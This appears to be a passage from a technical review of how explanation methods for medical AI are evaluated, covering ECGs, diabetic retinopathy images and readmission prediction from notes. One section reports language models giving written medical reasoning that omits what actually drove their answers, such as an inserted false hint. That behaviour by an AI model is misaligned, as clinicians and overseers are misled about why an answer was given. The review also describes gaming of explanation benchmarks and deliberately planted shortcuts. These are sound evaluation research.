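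The SIGN correction raised the share of LRP-ε's score in the ischaemia region from 4.6% to 63.8%, but lowered coverage on right bundle branch block (RBBB) from 97.0% to 87.0%. A developer who tested only on bundle branch block would therefore choose the uncorrected version, which assigns almost no relevance to the ST segment.

The SIGN correction also spreads the scores along the QRS complex, whereas methods that follow signal height concentrate them on a single point, usually the R peak. The wider spread better matches a diagnosis based on the complex's width and shape, but coverage doesn't reflect this difference because the marked region contains the entire complex.

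Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they proposed SIGN in earlier work, and they tested only one network design. Their ranking stayed broadly the same when they moved the edges of the regions by 10 time steps. When they widened the regions by 20 steps on each side, several methods that follow signal height rose above chance on every condition, because the wider regions took in the QRS complex. LRP-ε with SIGN still had the best worst-case result at every setting.

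### ECG maps without a fixed reference

Earlier researchers often concluded from heatmaps that a network had learned medical criteria. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, examined a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. Bender's team computed Integrated Gradients for 200 patients with LBBB, 200 with atrial fibrillation and 200 healthy people, and averaged the scores over heartbeats. For LBBB, the highest scores fell on the QRS complex. They concluded that the network had learned "cardiology textbook knowledge".

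This evidence is weak because, judging by the results from Gumpfer and colleagues, Integrated Gradients tends to mark the QRS complex anyway. It also marked the complex for atrial fibrillation, although Bender and colleagues note that the complex has a similar shape in that condition and in healthy people. They assumed the network was using the irregular spacing of the beats, but a preference for tall waves would produce the same map.

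The comparison with LRP suggests the same. Two LRP rules that use the signal's height concentrated their scores around the R peaks. A third rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, gave higher scores to the waves between those peaks.

The results across leads were also mixed. V1 stood out for LBBB. The typical score in V4 to V6 was close to zero, even though the broad, notched R wave appears in V5 and V6. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the network might not have learned that sign. A coverage score that pools all leads would not show this difference between leads.

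Their maps also contained evidence against a diagnosis. In healthy people, the normal T wave had strongly negative scores for LBBB. Gumpfer and colleagues exclude such evidence from coverage, because guidelines mark only where the signs of a condition should appear.

A specialist can instead mark individual recordings. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a patient with a block in one of the two divisions of the left bundle. The heatmap and the cardiologist's marks had a Dice coefficient of 0.71 (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match). The heatmap's scores dropped wherever the signal crossed zero, including in leads V5 and V6, and stayed low over long, shallow features such as the T wave. Signal height therefore affected the heatmap even in a case chosen to illustrate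 good agreement.

In *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025) compared gradient maps of photographed ECGs with the markings of three heart-rhythm specialists. The mean correlation was 0.94 for premature ventricular beats and 0.96 for atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm in the upper chambers. For bundle branch block, they give only example images. In one, of left bundle branch block, the map highlights most of the signal, which they interpret as agreement with the wide QRS criterion.

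Gliner and colleagues' examples also show how easily a reader can find agreement after seeing the map. For a slow heartbeat, one network's map marked the long flat stretches between beats, while a modified network's map marked the peaks. The researchers accept both as signs of a slow rate, but a reference region fixed in advance would have matched at most one of them well.

### Heatmaps compared with outlined lesions

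For diabetic retinopathy, the reference is the lesions that specialists have outlined on each photograph. The Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD) has 81 such photographs, with separate outlines for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates ("cotton wool" spots).

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, used IDRiD to compare ten heatmap methods on three networks. They divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. They then selected the 15 cells with the most lesion area and the 15 with the highest heatmap scores, and counted the cells that appeared in both sets:

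$$\text{ECS} = \frac{|\text{top}_{15}(\text{lesions})\cap\text{top}_{15}(\text{heatmap})|}{\min(15,\,n)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells that contain any lesion. In the two best examples, 11 of the 15 cells matched, for a score of 0.73. Microaneurysms made up only 1% of the lesion area, so the researchers gave each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel.

Average scores on 54 photographs ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. Choosing 15 of the 100 cells at random would give about 0.15, or about 0.19 if the choice were limited to cells within a round retina that fills the picture. The weakest combinations therefore scored barely higher than random choice within the retina. The best combination was Grad-CAM on the VGG16 network, and its score fell only slightly, to 0.48, on 27 further photographs.

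For this comparison, Van Craenendonck and colleagues tuned Grad-CAM by trying it on every layer of each network and keeping the layer whose maps best matched the lesions. They chose the best of 16 LRP settings in a similar way. This is a reasonable way to build a lesion finder, but the layer that best matches the lesions isn't necessarily the one that best reflects the network's decision.

The reference was also incomplete because IDRiD has no outlines for new vessels, beaded veins or abnormal small vessels within the retina, although these findings help to define grades 3 and 4. Of the 54 photographs, 35 were grade 3 or 4. A map that correctly marked the new vessels in a grade 4 eye would be scored lower for doing so.

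Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used a much easier criterion. They counted a match if the brightest 10% of a Grad-CAM map, or the brightest 3% of an Integrated Gradients map, shared even one pixel with a lesion. In their worked example, the shared area was only 0.5% of the combined area for one type of lesion and 1.9% for another.

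By this criterion, Grad-CAM touched a haemorrhage in 164 of 168 correctly graded severe cases in which specialists had outlined the lesions. But a severe case can have more than 80 haemorrhages, so almost any map would meet the criterion. If 80 dots were scattered at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given tenth of the picture would be $0.9^{80}$, or about 0.02%.

Matches were also common when the network was wrong. The Grad-CAM map overlapped a haemorrhage in 73 of 88 severe cases that the network misgraded. In proliferative cases, it did so in 40 of 50 correctly graded photographs and 54 of 60 misgraded ones. A doctor could therefore not use a highlighted haemorrhage to decide whether to trust the grade. The maps also highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the central retina and specks that probably came from dust on the camera lens.

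A stricter test gave much lower scores. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) adapted DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, to detect retinopathy. For 49 photographs that the network had classified correctly, they compared the IDRiD lesion outlines with maps from Grad-CAM and from HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activity cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. Both methods had an average Dice coefficient of 0.13. The brightest point of the map lay on a lesion in 12% of photographs for Grad-CAM and 16% for HiResCAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

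The coarseness of the network's map explains part of the low overlap. The map had 16 by 16 cells, each covering 196 pixels of the reduced photograph. If it highlighted exactly one cell, containing a four-pixel lesion, the Dice coefficient would be $2\times4/(196+4) = 0.04$. The brightest point is less affected by coarseness, but it rarely matched a lesion either.

The network may also be partly responsible. Its training data had one diagnosis per patient, which Verma and colleagues applied to both eyes, so some healthy eyes were probably labeled "retinopathy". Its AUROC was 0.758 on held-out patients from the same collection.

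### Disagreement over lesions and grades

Specialists cannot always tell whether a mark on the retina is a lesion. *MAPLES-DR* (2024) presents lesion outlines made for explainable screening. It has separate categories for uncertain bright lesions and uncertain red lesions, so researchers need not treat every outline as equally reliable.

Specialists also disagree about the diagnosis, and *MAPLES-DR* calls this variation between observers "not negligible". Biswas and colleagues used 1,593 photographs from the Retinal-Lesions collection, for which ophthalmologists had regraded the photographs and outlined the lesions. In 640 of them, or 40%, the new grade differed from the original EyePACS grade. The ophthalmologists had outlined microaneurysms in some photographs that EyePACS had labelled as free of retinopathy. A heatmap that marks one of these microaneurysms can be correct even though it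 contradicts the EyePACS grade.

Outlines also differ in size between collections. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, compared three collections after scaling the photographs to the same width. The median outlined microaneurysm covered 78 square pixels in FGADR, 21 in IDRiD and 12 in DDR. Their new network, which detects learned lesion patterns, located lesions well in DDR and IDRiD, but on FGADR, Grad-CAM maps from ordinary networks located several types of lesion better. Small errors of position matter less when outlines are larger, so the choice of collection may determine which method appears best.

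Using software instead of specialists to mark lesions adds errors. Biswas and colleagues trained networks to outline lesions and then repeated the comparison. In 20 of 22 healthy eyes that their grading network had classified correctly, the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM appeared to overlap hard exudates, although healthy eyes have none. The outlining network had probably mistaken normal tissue for exudates.

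Similar totals can hide such errors. For 26 misgraded photographs with moderate retinopathy, the automatic check and a manual check each found that Grad-CAM had marked microaneurysms in 18. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.26. Given these totals, the two checks therefore agreed on only 12 photographs.

### Finding some lesions and finding all of them

A network often needs only a few lesions to classify a photograph. One clear haemorrhage is enough to classify retinopathy as more than mild, so a map that marks only that haemorrhage may be a faithful explanation, even if the photograph contains 40 others.

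*DR|GRADUATE* (2019) describes a network that bases its grade on the most relevant regions, so its maps are not expected to highlight every lesion. Similarly, Biswas and colleagues ignore the size of the overlap in their own test because, they say, a heatmap shows what most influenced the grade and is not meant to outline all the damage.

Precision is the share of places marked on a map that are lesions, and recall is the share of lesions that the map marks. A map that marks three of 40 haemorrhages and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 7.5%. Recall also depends on how researchers count. In *Zoom-in-Net* (2017), regions chosen from the network's attention maps recovered 76% of the lesions that an ophthalmologist had boxed. When finding one lesion per person was enough, the figure rose to 83%.

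The appropriate measure depends on the grade and on how the doctor will use the map. One marked microaneurysm is enough to tell grade 1 from grade 0, but three marked haemorrhages do not show that an eye meets the criterion for grade 3. If a doctor uses the map as a checklist of places to examine, low recall is dangerous because unmarked lesions may go unnoticed. Overlap scores on IDRiD average over these situations.

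### Readmission has no reference region

Gumpfer and colleagues point out that many tasks have no defined ground truth for what a model should attend to. Readmission is one of these, because no phrase in a discharge summary defines it the way a widened QRS complex helps define complete RBBB.

A doctor could underline known risk factors, such as several recent admissions or a long list of medicines. These make a return to hospital more likely but don't guarantee it, and a patient with none of them may still return after a fall. Comparing a heatmap with the underlining would therefore measure agreement with the doctor's view of the risk.

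Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle which parts of a patient's notes were good evidence. If a patient returns with an infected wound, a reviewer could underline the sentence about the wound, but that sentence may have been weak evidence on the day of discharge, when the same words appeared in the notes of many patients who recovered. The reviewer would also have used the outcome to choose the evidence, the same leak of information that makes class-dependent explanations look too good.

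Coverage, which counts only positive scores, would also give a map no credit for recognising the evidence against readmission.

### Agreement does not reveal what the network used

Even with a perfect reference, coverage and lesion overlap measure only plausibility, as Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge. Coverage can be low because the network ignored the marked region or because the method failed to show that the network used it. It can also be high when the method highlights a region that the network ignored, like the QRS complexes in the electrical hum example.

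The result for ischaemia has the same ambiguity. The SIGN version of LRP-ε gives the map that a cardiologist would expect, but the large gap between it and LRP-ε doesn't show which map is closer to what the network used. The network might rely on the ST segment, or on changes in the T wave that often accompany ischaemia.

Plausibility rankings can also conflict with the results of tests on the network. Van Craenendonck and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail randomisation tests on images, agreed best with lesions on the ResNet50 network. SmoothGrad had a normalised coverage of only 12.3% on RBBB, although disturbing the points it scored highest reduced the Utrecht networks' performance to chance. The two ECG studies used different networks and data, so this contrast doesn't show which test is wrong, but a good score on one test can't be used in place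 of a good score on the other.

To show that a marked lesion influenced the grade, researchers have to alter the network or the photograph and see how the grade changes. Zhang and colleagues could alter the network directly because it calculates the grade only from its responses to 14 learned lesion patterns. They set these responses to zero one at a time, starting with the patterns that contributed most to the grade. After seven, the agreement between predicted and true grades had fallen to zero on both DDR and IDRiD, much faster than when they removed patterns in random order. An ordinary network has no such list of responses, so researchers would have to remove the lesions from the photograph and run the network again. The result would depend on what they replaced the lesions with.

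## Tests on clinical notes and written explanations

Removing a word from a clinical note is easier than removing a lesion from a retinal image, because the researcher doesn't have to invent pixels to fill the gap. A researcher can delete "pneumonia" from a discharge summary, run the network again and measure how much the predicted risk of readmission changes. But deleting one word can reverse the meaning of the words around it, and the network usually processes a long summary in pieces.

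### Word scores in a note that is split into segments

ClinicalBERT, the readmission network by Huang and colleagues, combines the highest and the average of the segments' probabilities. Many segments contain nothing relevant to readmission and would dilute a plain average, while the highest value alone might come from one noisy segment. The combined rule did 3 to 8% better than averaging, and ClinicalBERT reached an AUROC of 0.714 on discharge summaries.

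With their setting of $c = 2$, the formula can be rewritten as

$$P = \frac{2P_{\max} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i}{n+2},$$

so the segment with the highest probability counts three times and every other segment once. Suppose five segments have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a combined risk of 0.51. Deleting a word that lowers its segment's probability by 0.1 lowers the combined risk by 0.043 if the word is in the top segment, and by 0.014 if it is in any other. Heatmaps drawn separately for each segment would show the two words as equally important.

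The distortion grows with the length of the note. In *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the discharge summaries for one task averaged 1,858 tokens, or about 15 segments of 128 tokens. At that length, a word outside the top-scoring segment changes the note's score by only a seventeenth as much as it changes its own segment's score.

Cutting the text can also separate a negation from what it negates. If one segment ends with "denies" and the next begins with "chest pain", the network processes the second segment as if the patient had chest pain. Deleting a word also shifts every later cut, so part of the change in predicted risk may come from the new boundaries. Replacing the word with a mask token avoids this. A diagnosis may also appear several times in a summary, in the history, the account of the stay and the final list, so deleting one mention may change little even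 if the network relies heavily on the diagnosis.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common measures turn word deletion into a score for a set of highlighted words $e$. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class given the whole note, and $x \setminus e$ the note without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those words disappear, and sufficiency is the change when only they remain:

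$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x\setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

Higher scores are better for both measures as defined in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, which reverses the sign of the original sufficiency measure.

In the table's example, a hypothetical model reads the note "Pt has heart failure. Denies chest pain." and predicts a 60% chance of readmission. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

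| Highlighted words | Probability from these words alone | Probability from the rest | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart failure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| chest pain | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| denies | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| heart failure, denies chest pain | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

"Chest pain" has the best sufficiency, although the patient has none. Deleting "denies" changes the prediction more than any other deletion, but the word has the worst scores because it counts against the predicted class. Given only the five highlighted words, the model predicts exactly the same probability as for the full note, yet "heart failure" alone scores better on both measures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency therefore favour displays that show only evidence for the predicted class, much as class-dependent maps do. Scoring the absolute difference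 between $f(e)$ and $f(x)$ would at least rank the five-word display first on sufficiency.

A researcher has to delete the whole phrase "denies chest pain" to measure what the negative finding contributes without reversing it. In this example, deleting it would raise the predicted risk from 60% to about 70%.

### High scores without better explanations

A developer can raise both scores without changing which words are highlighted. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a wrapper around the original model that uses a trained detector to tell whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted tenth of a text or the remainder. The wrapper passes complete texts to the model unchanged, so predictions and highlights stay the same. It returns full confidence in the predicted class when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence in that class when given the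 remainder.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME scored 0.38 without the wrapper. The same paper also shows two ways to game scores from a separately trained evaluator. The first is the word-association trick described earlier. For the second, the researchers queried the evaluator and highlighted any single word that made it output the predicted label. The evaluator then matched the original model's accuracy exactly, although the choice of word had nothing to do with how the model had reached its prediction.

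These texts were not clinical, but the same tricks would work on discharge summaries. The wrapper works because mutilated texts are easy to recognise and nothing in a model's normal use determines how it should respond to them. Altered notes that still read like real ones would be much harder to detect.

### The dispute over attention weights

BERT-type networks also produce numbers that look like ready-made explanations. These are the weights, called attention, with which each layer averages over the tokens. They are positive and add up to 1. For a token with query vector $q$, and a matrix $K$ of key vectors of length $d$ for all the tokens, they are

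$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Huang and colleagues proposed using these weights to interpret ClinicalBERT. They showed the weights from one of its 144 attention mechanisms on a sentence about a man with heart failure and sepsis, and the highest weights fell on "acute" and "chronic". This is plausible because chronic illness predicts readmission, but it does not show what the other 143 mechanisms did or whether the predicted risk would fall without the word "chronic".

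Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022 in *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare*. Attention was the most common technique, used in 11 papers, and they found no systematic way of evaluating explanations across the field. A few papers worked with units larger than words. One predicted early readmission of psychiatric patients from the topics and sentiment of their notes.

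Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Two of their tasks, detecting diabetes and distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia, used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Their main networks processed the words in sequence, in both directions, and then took a single attention-weighted average. On the summaries, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was only 0.38 to 0.47 in these networks, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the sequential layer causes the mismatch. When the network computes the attention weights, each word's representation already contains information from other words, so a high weight on one word may reflect its neighbours.

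They also replaced the weights of trained networks. Shuffling them often barely changed the prediction, and a deliberate search often found very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. They argue that if two contradictory heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be considered the reason for it. An exception was notes that the network classified as diabetic, where shuffling changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in such notes are almost conclusive.

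Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search was too unconstrained, because it set the weights directly, one note at a time, whereas in a real network a trained component computes them. They instead trained complete rival networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. For diabetes, a rival matched the original's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.775, and its weights diverged from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Alternative weights therefore exist, but they differ less from the original's than the earlier search suggested.

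Wiegreffe and Pinter then fixed the attention weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with a rival's. They conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. But the rival in that comparison was a more extreme one with an F1 score of only 0.690, so its weights may have done worse partly because it was a weaker model. On anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's (0.932 and 0.931), which supports Jain and Wallace.

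The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations and agree that rival weights should worry anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. But they think a plausible explanation need not be the only possible one. Their guide test shows that attention finds words informative about the diagnosis, but not that the model relied on them. Neither paper tested BERT, but it mixes information between tokens in each of its 12 layers, so the suspected cause of the mismatch is present there too. Anyone who claims that attention weights are faithful would still have to alter the note and check whether the prediction changes.

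### Reasons that language models write

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can state their reasons in prose. A written reason can refer to a fact, such as the patient's confusion, rather than to particular words. It can also be fluent and medically sensible but unrelated to what determined the answer. Recent tests change the facts of a case and compare the effect on the answer with the stated reasons. Most use MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

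Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, took 30 questions about patients and had GPT-4o list the facts in each one. For each fact, GPT-4o then rewrote the question so that a reader could no longer determine that fact. This avoids the problem with "denies", because the rewritten case leaves the fact open instead of reversing it. They collected 50 answers to each version and measured a fact's effect as the KL divergence between the distributions of answers to the original and rewritten questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between this effect and how often the explanations implied that the fact had mattered.

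The score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals are so wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5, 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) that the order of the models means little. One question shows how a low score can arise. It is about the best long-term care for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

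*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

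They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. However, the two rates are based on very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT initially answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly, so its correction rate is based on only those eight. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

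A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives clearer evidence, because they knew what had changed the models' answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it. They added a false hint to each question, such as a statement that option B was correct. The models chose the hinted answer in 74 to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

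The largest of the three tests covers 150 questions and six mostly small models. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed mentions of one concept at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). Two models that agreed on an answer usually named different concepts. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

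Redundancy could produce the same pattern. An easy case may contain three facts that each point to the diagnosis, so removing one doesn't change the answer even if the model used all three. The researchers found that removals changed more answers on harder questions, which fits this explanation. Checking only the multiple-choice answer also misses some effects, because a model's confidence can drop from 99% to 60% while its choice stays the same. The figures of 10% and 23% therefore don't mean that the remaining reasons were false.

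Chance has the opposite effect, because answers can change even when nothing is removed. If a model gives its most common answer in a share $a$ of repeated runs, two runs of the same unaltered question will differ with a probability of at least $1-a$. For OpenBioLLM, the weakest of the six models, $a$ averaged 0.73, so at least 27% of answers would change by chance, and its measured score was 28%. If the removal runs used the same randomness setting as the repeated runs, that score could be entirely noise. For DeepSeek-R1, with $a = 0.92$, 8 to 15% of answers would change by chance, and the score was 33%. In Bolla and colleagues' printed example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although their summary of the case never mentions that diagnosis. Repeating the unaltered question as a control would show how many of the changes are due to the removals.

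*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the results above, because Matton and colleagues' correlations are all positive. The explanations contained some information about what mattered, but not enough to rely on in an individual case.

In some systems, one method scores the inputs and a language model puts the scores into words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes such a system and splits its text into single claims for checking. Explanations from these systems can be wrong if the scores misrepresent the predictor or the text misrepresents the scores.

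Tests that judge a written reason by how well it supports the answer are also prone to label leakage, because a reason can score well just by stating the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared reasons written by people with the bare sentence "The answer is True" on general-knowledge questions. An existing measure gave the human reasons 0.138 and the bare sentence 0.406. The paper's own measure, which trains the evaluator to ignore words that give away the answer, gave the human reasons 0.115 and the bare sentence 0.038. By the older measure, "this patient will probably be back within a month" would score well as an explanation of a readmission forecast, although it only restates the forecast.

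An exam question is also a tidy paragraph with one correct option, unlike a patient's record, which grows over years and repeats or contradicts itself. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that no scoring rubric yet includes a faithfulness test on such records.

### Predicting a readmission and preventing one

Deleting a word from a clinical note shows whether the word affects the network's prediction, but not whether what it refers to affects the patient's risk. Suppose that the predicted risk of readmission falls when a social worker's name is deleted. The name influenced the prediction, probably because she sees patients who have difficulties at home. Suppose also that 40% of her patients return within 30 days, compared with 20% of other patients, but that 50% of hers would return without her help. Her name then raises the predicted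 risk even though her work prevents readmissions. If a manager removed her because the explanation highlighted her name, more patients would be readmitted.

*The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction* (2023) shows the same difficulty in real data, although its models used coded records instead of notes. It covers 15,612 hospital stays of Swedish patients with heart failure. Those who returned within 100 days had averaged 8.1 hospital stays in the previous five years, compared with 4.4 for the others. A history of frequent stays is a good reason to give a patient a follow-up call, but clinicians cannot change that history.

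Treatments are harder to interpret, although they look easier to act on. In the same data, 17% of the readmitted patients had a prescription for an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug, at discharge, compared with 23% of the others. The drug may prevent readmissions, but doctors may also withhold it from patients with failing kidneys, and severely reduced kidney function was more common among those who returned (20% against 13%). A SHAP score describes how the model used the prescription and can't distinguish between these possibilities, although the study calls its SHAP explanations actionable. A randomised trial or a careful comparison of otherwise similar patients could distinguish between them.

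*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws a related distinction for language models between identifying the facts that support the current answer and identifying a realistic change that would make a different answer appropriate. A model may be good at one and poor at the other, and staff planning a discharge need the second ability.

Huang and colleagues point out that doctors may write the discharge summary after the patient has left, when a readmission prediction can no longer change the hospital care. They therefore also tested ClinicalBERT on notes from the first two or three days of a stay, where its AUROC was about 0.67.

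## Whether explanations expose a model that relies on the wrong signal

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid clinical link to the condition. A network that has learned one can score well on test data from the same source, where the shortcut also works, and then fail at another hospital. A heatmap that highlights the wrong area might reveal the fault before clinicians use the model on patients.

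### A possible shortcut in each task

*Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) describes how photographs from different retinal cameras can differ in hue, and how the choice of camera can correlate with a patient attribute such as ethnicity. If a specialist clinic and a mobile screening unit used different cameras, hue would also predict retinopathy, because the clinic sees sicker patients. *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening* (2026) also warns that networks exploit scanner signatures and image-processing steps.

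A pacemaker's pulse appears on an ECG as a narrow spike just before the QRS complex. *ArrythML* (2026) notes that the paced beat often has an altered QRS shape. Pacing from the right ventricle typically produces a wide complex that resembles LBBB. A network could therefore learn to predict LBBB from the spike and miss LBBB in people without a pacemaker.

A readmission model might wrongly rely on the template a ward uses for its notes. Liu (2018), in *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records*, found that a language model could learn many common templates from MIMIC-III. If a heart-failure ward had its own headings, the model could use them as a sign of high risk, and its predictions would change when the hospital redesigned the form.

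### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such models by altering the training data. For a model that estimates bone age from X-rays of children's hands, they added a hospital tag to the images in the pre-puberty class. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

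They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. Taking images that the model did not assign to class $j$, they added the signal $c$ and measured how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \mid \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

A model counted as reliant if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

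The ideal map for a model that relies on the tag marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Reliant model's map and ideal map | Normal model's map and ideal map | Reliant and normal models' maps, no tag in the image |
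|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For plain gradients, the difference in similarity was only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal than the reliant model's (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the same method leaves the tag unmarked on a model known to be sound.

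*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) extended the design to LIME, SHAP and Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model that computes its prediction directly from the map it displays. The task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The study added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The test images contained the planted signal in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose as the models became more dependent on it, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

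Sun and colleagues measured the share of the planted signal's pixels that fell within the highest-scoring 10% of each map. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP located the small tag very well but the vertical lines poorly, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a tag fits inside one patch. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the signal.

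The test is harder to interpret for models trained without the signal. Sun and colleagues included only images whose prediction changed when they added the signal, up to 100 per test. Even a model trained on clean images had therefore reacted to the signal in those cases, so a faithful map could reasonably mark it. Their ideal score of zero for such models may be too strict.

### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

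In these tests the researchers knew which images to inspect and where to look. An engineer checking a new model usually knows neither, and may see only images without the shortcut. The last column of the table represents this situation. For three of the four methods, maps from the reliant and normal models were only weakly similar, so learning the shortcut did change the maps. But nothing in a map of a tag-free image points to a tag, and the engineer has no normal model for comparison. The ECG networks that Arends and colleagues retrained also produced different maps without any planted fault.

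Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without an explanation. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, the midpoint of the scale, in both groups. The only participants who rejected the model (median 2) knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

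*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from faulty and sound models statistically instead of by eye. It finds that the explanations often contain substantial information about the shortcut, but in a form that people cannot perceive. Several newer methods try to extract that information from many explanations at once.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on ECGs from PTB-XL. They replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the recordings labelled as left ventricular hypertrophy. When they added the same artefact to every test recording, the false-positive rate for that condition rose from 0.00 to 0.43, but overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94.

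To find the artefact, the researchers computed relevance scores for the network's internal units and grouped recordings with similar scores, so that an expert could inspect a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps. The altered recordings formed a coherent group, but they made up half of the cases, so a search for rare behaviour would have missed them. A second method, which sorts predictions into typical strategies, found one that covered 50% of the cases and focused on the artefact. Neither method requires knowing the shortcut in advance, but an expert still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, and in this experiment the researchers already knew about the artefact.

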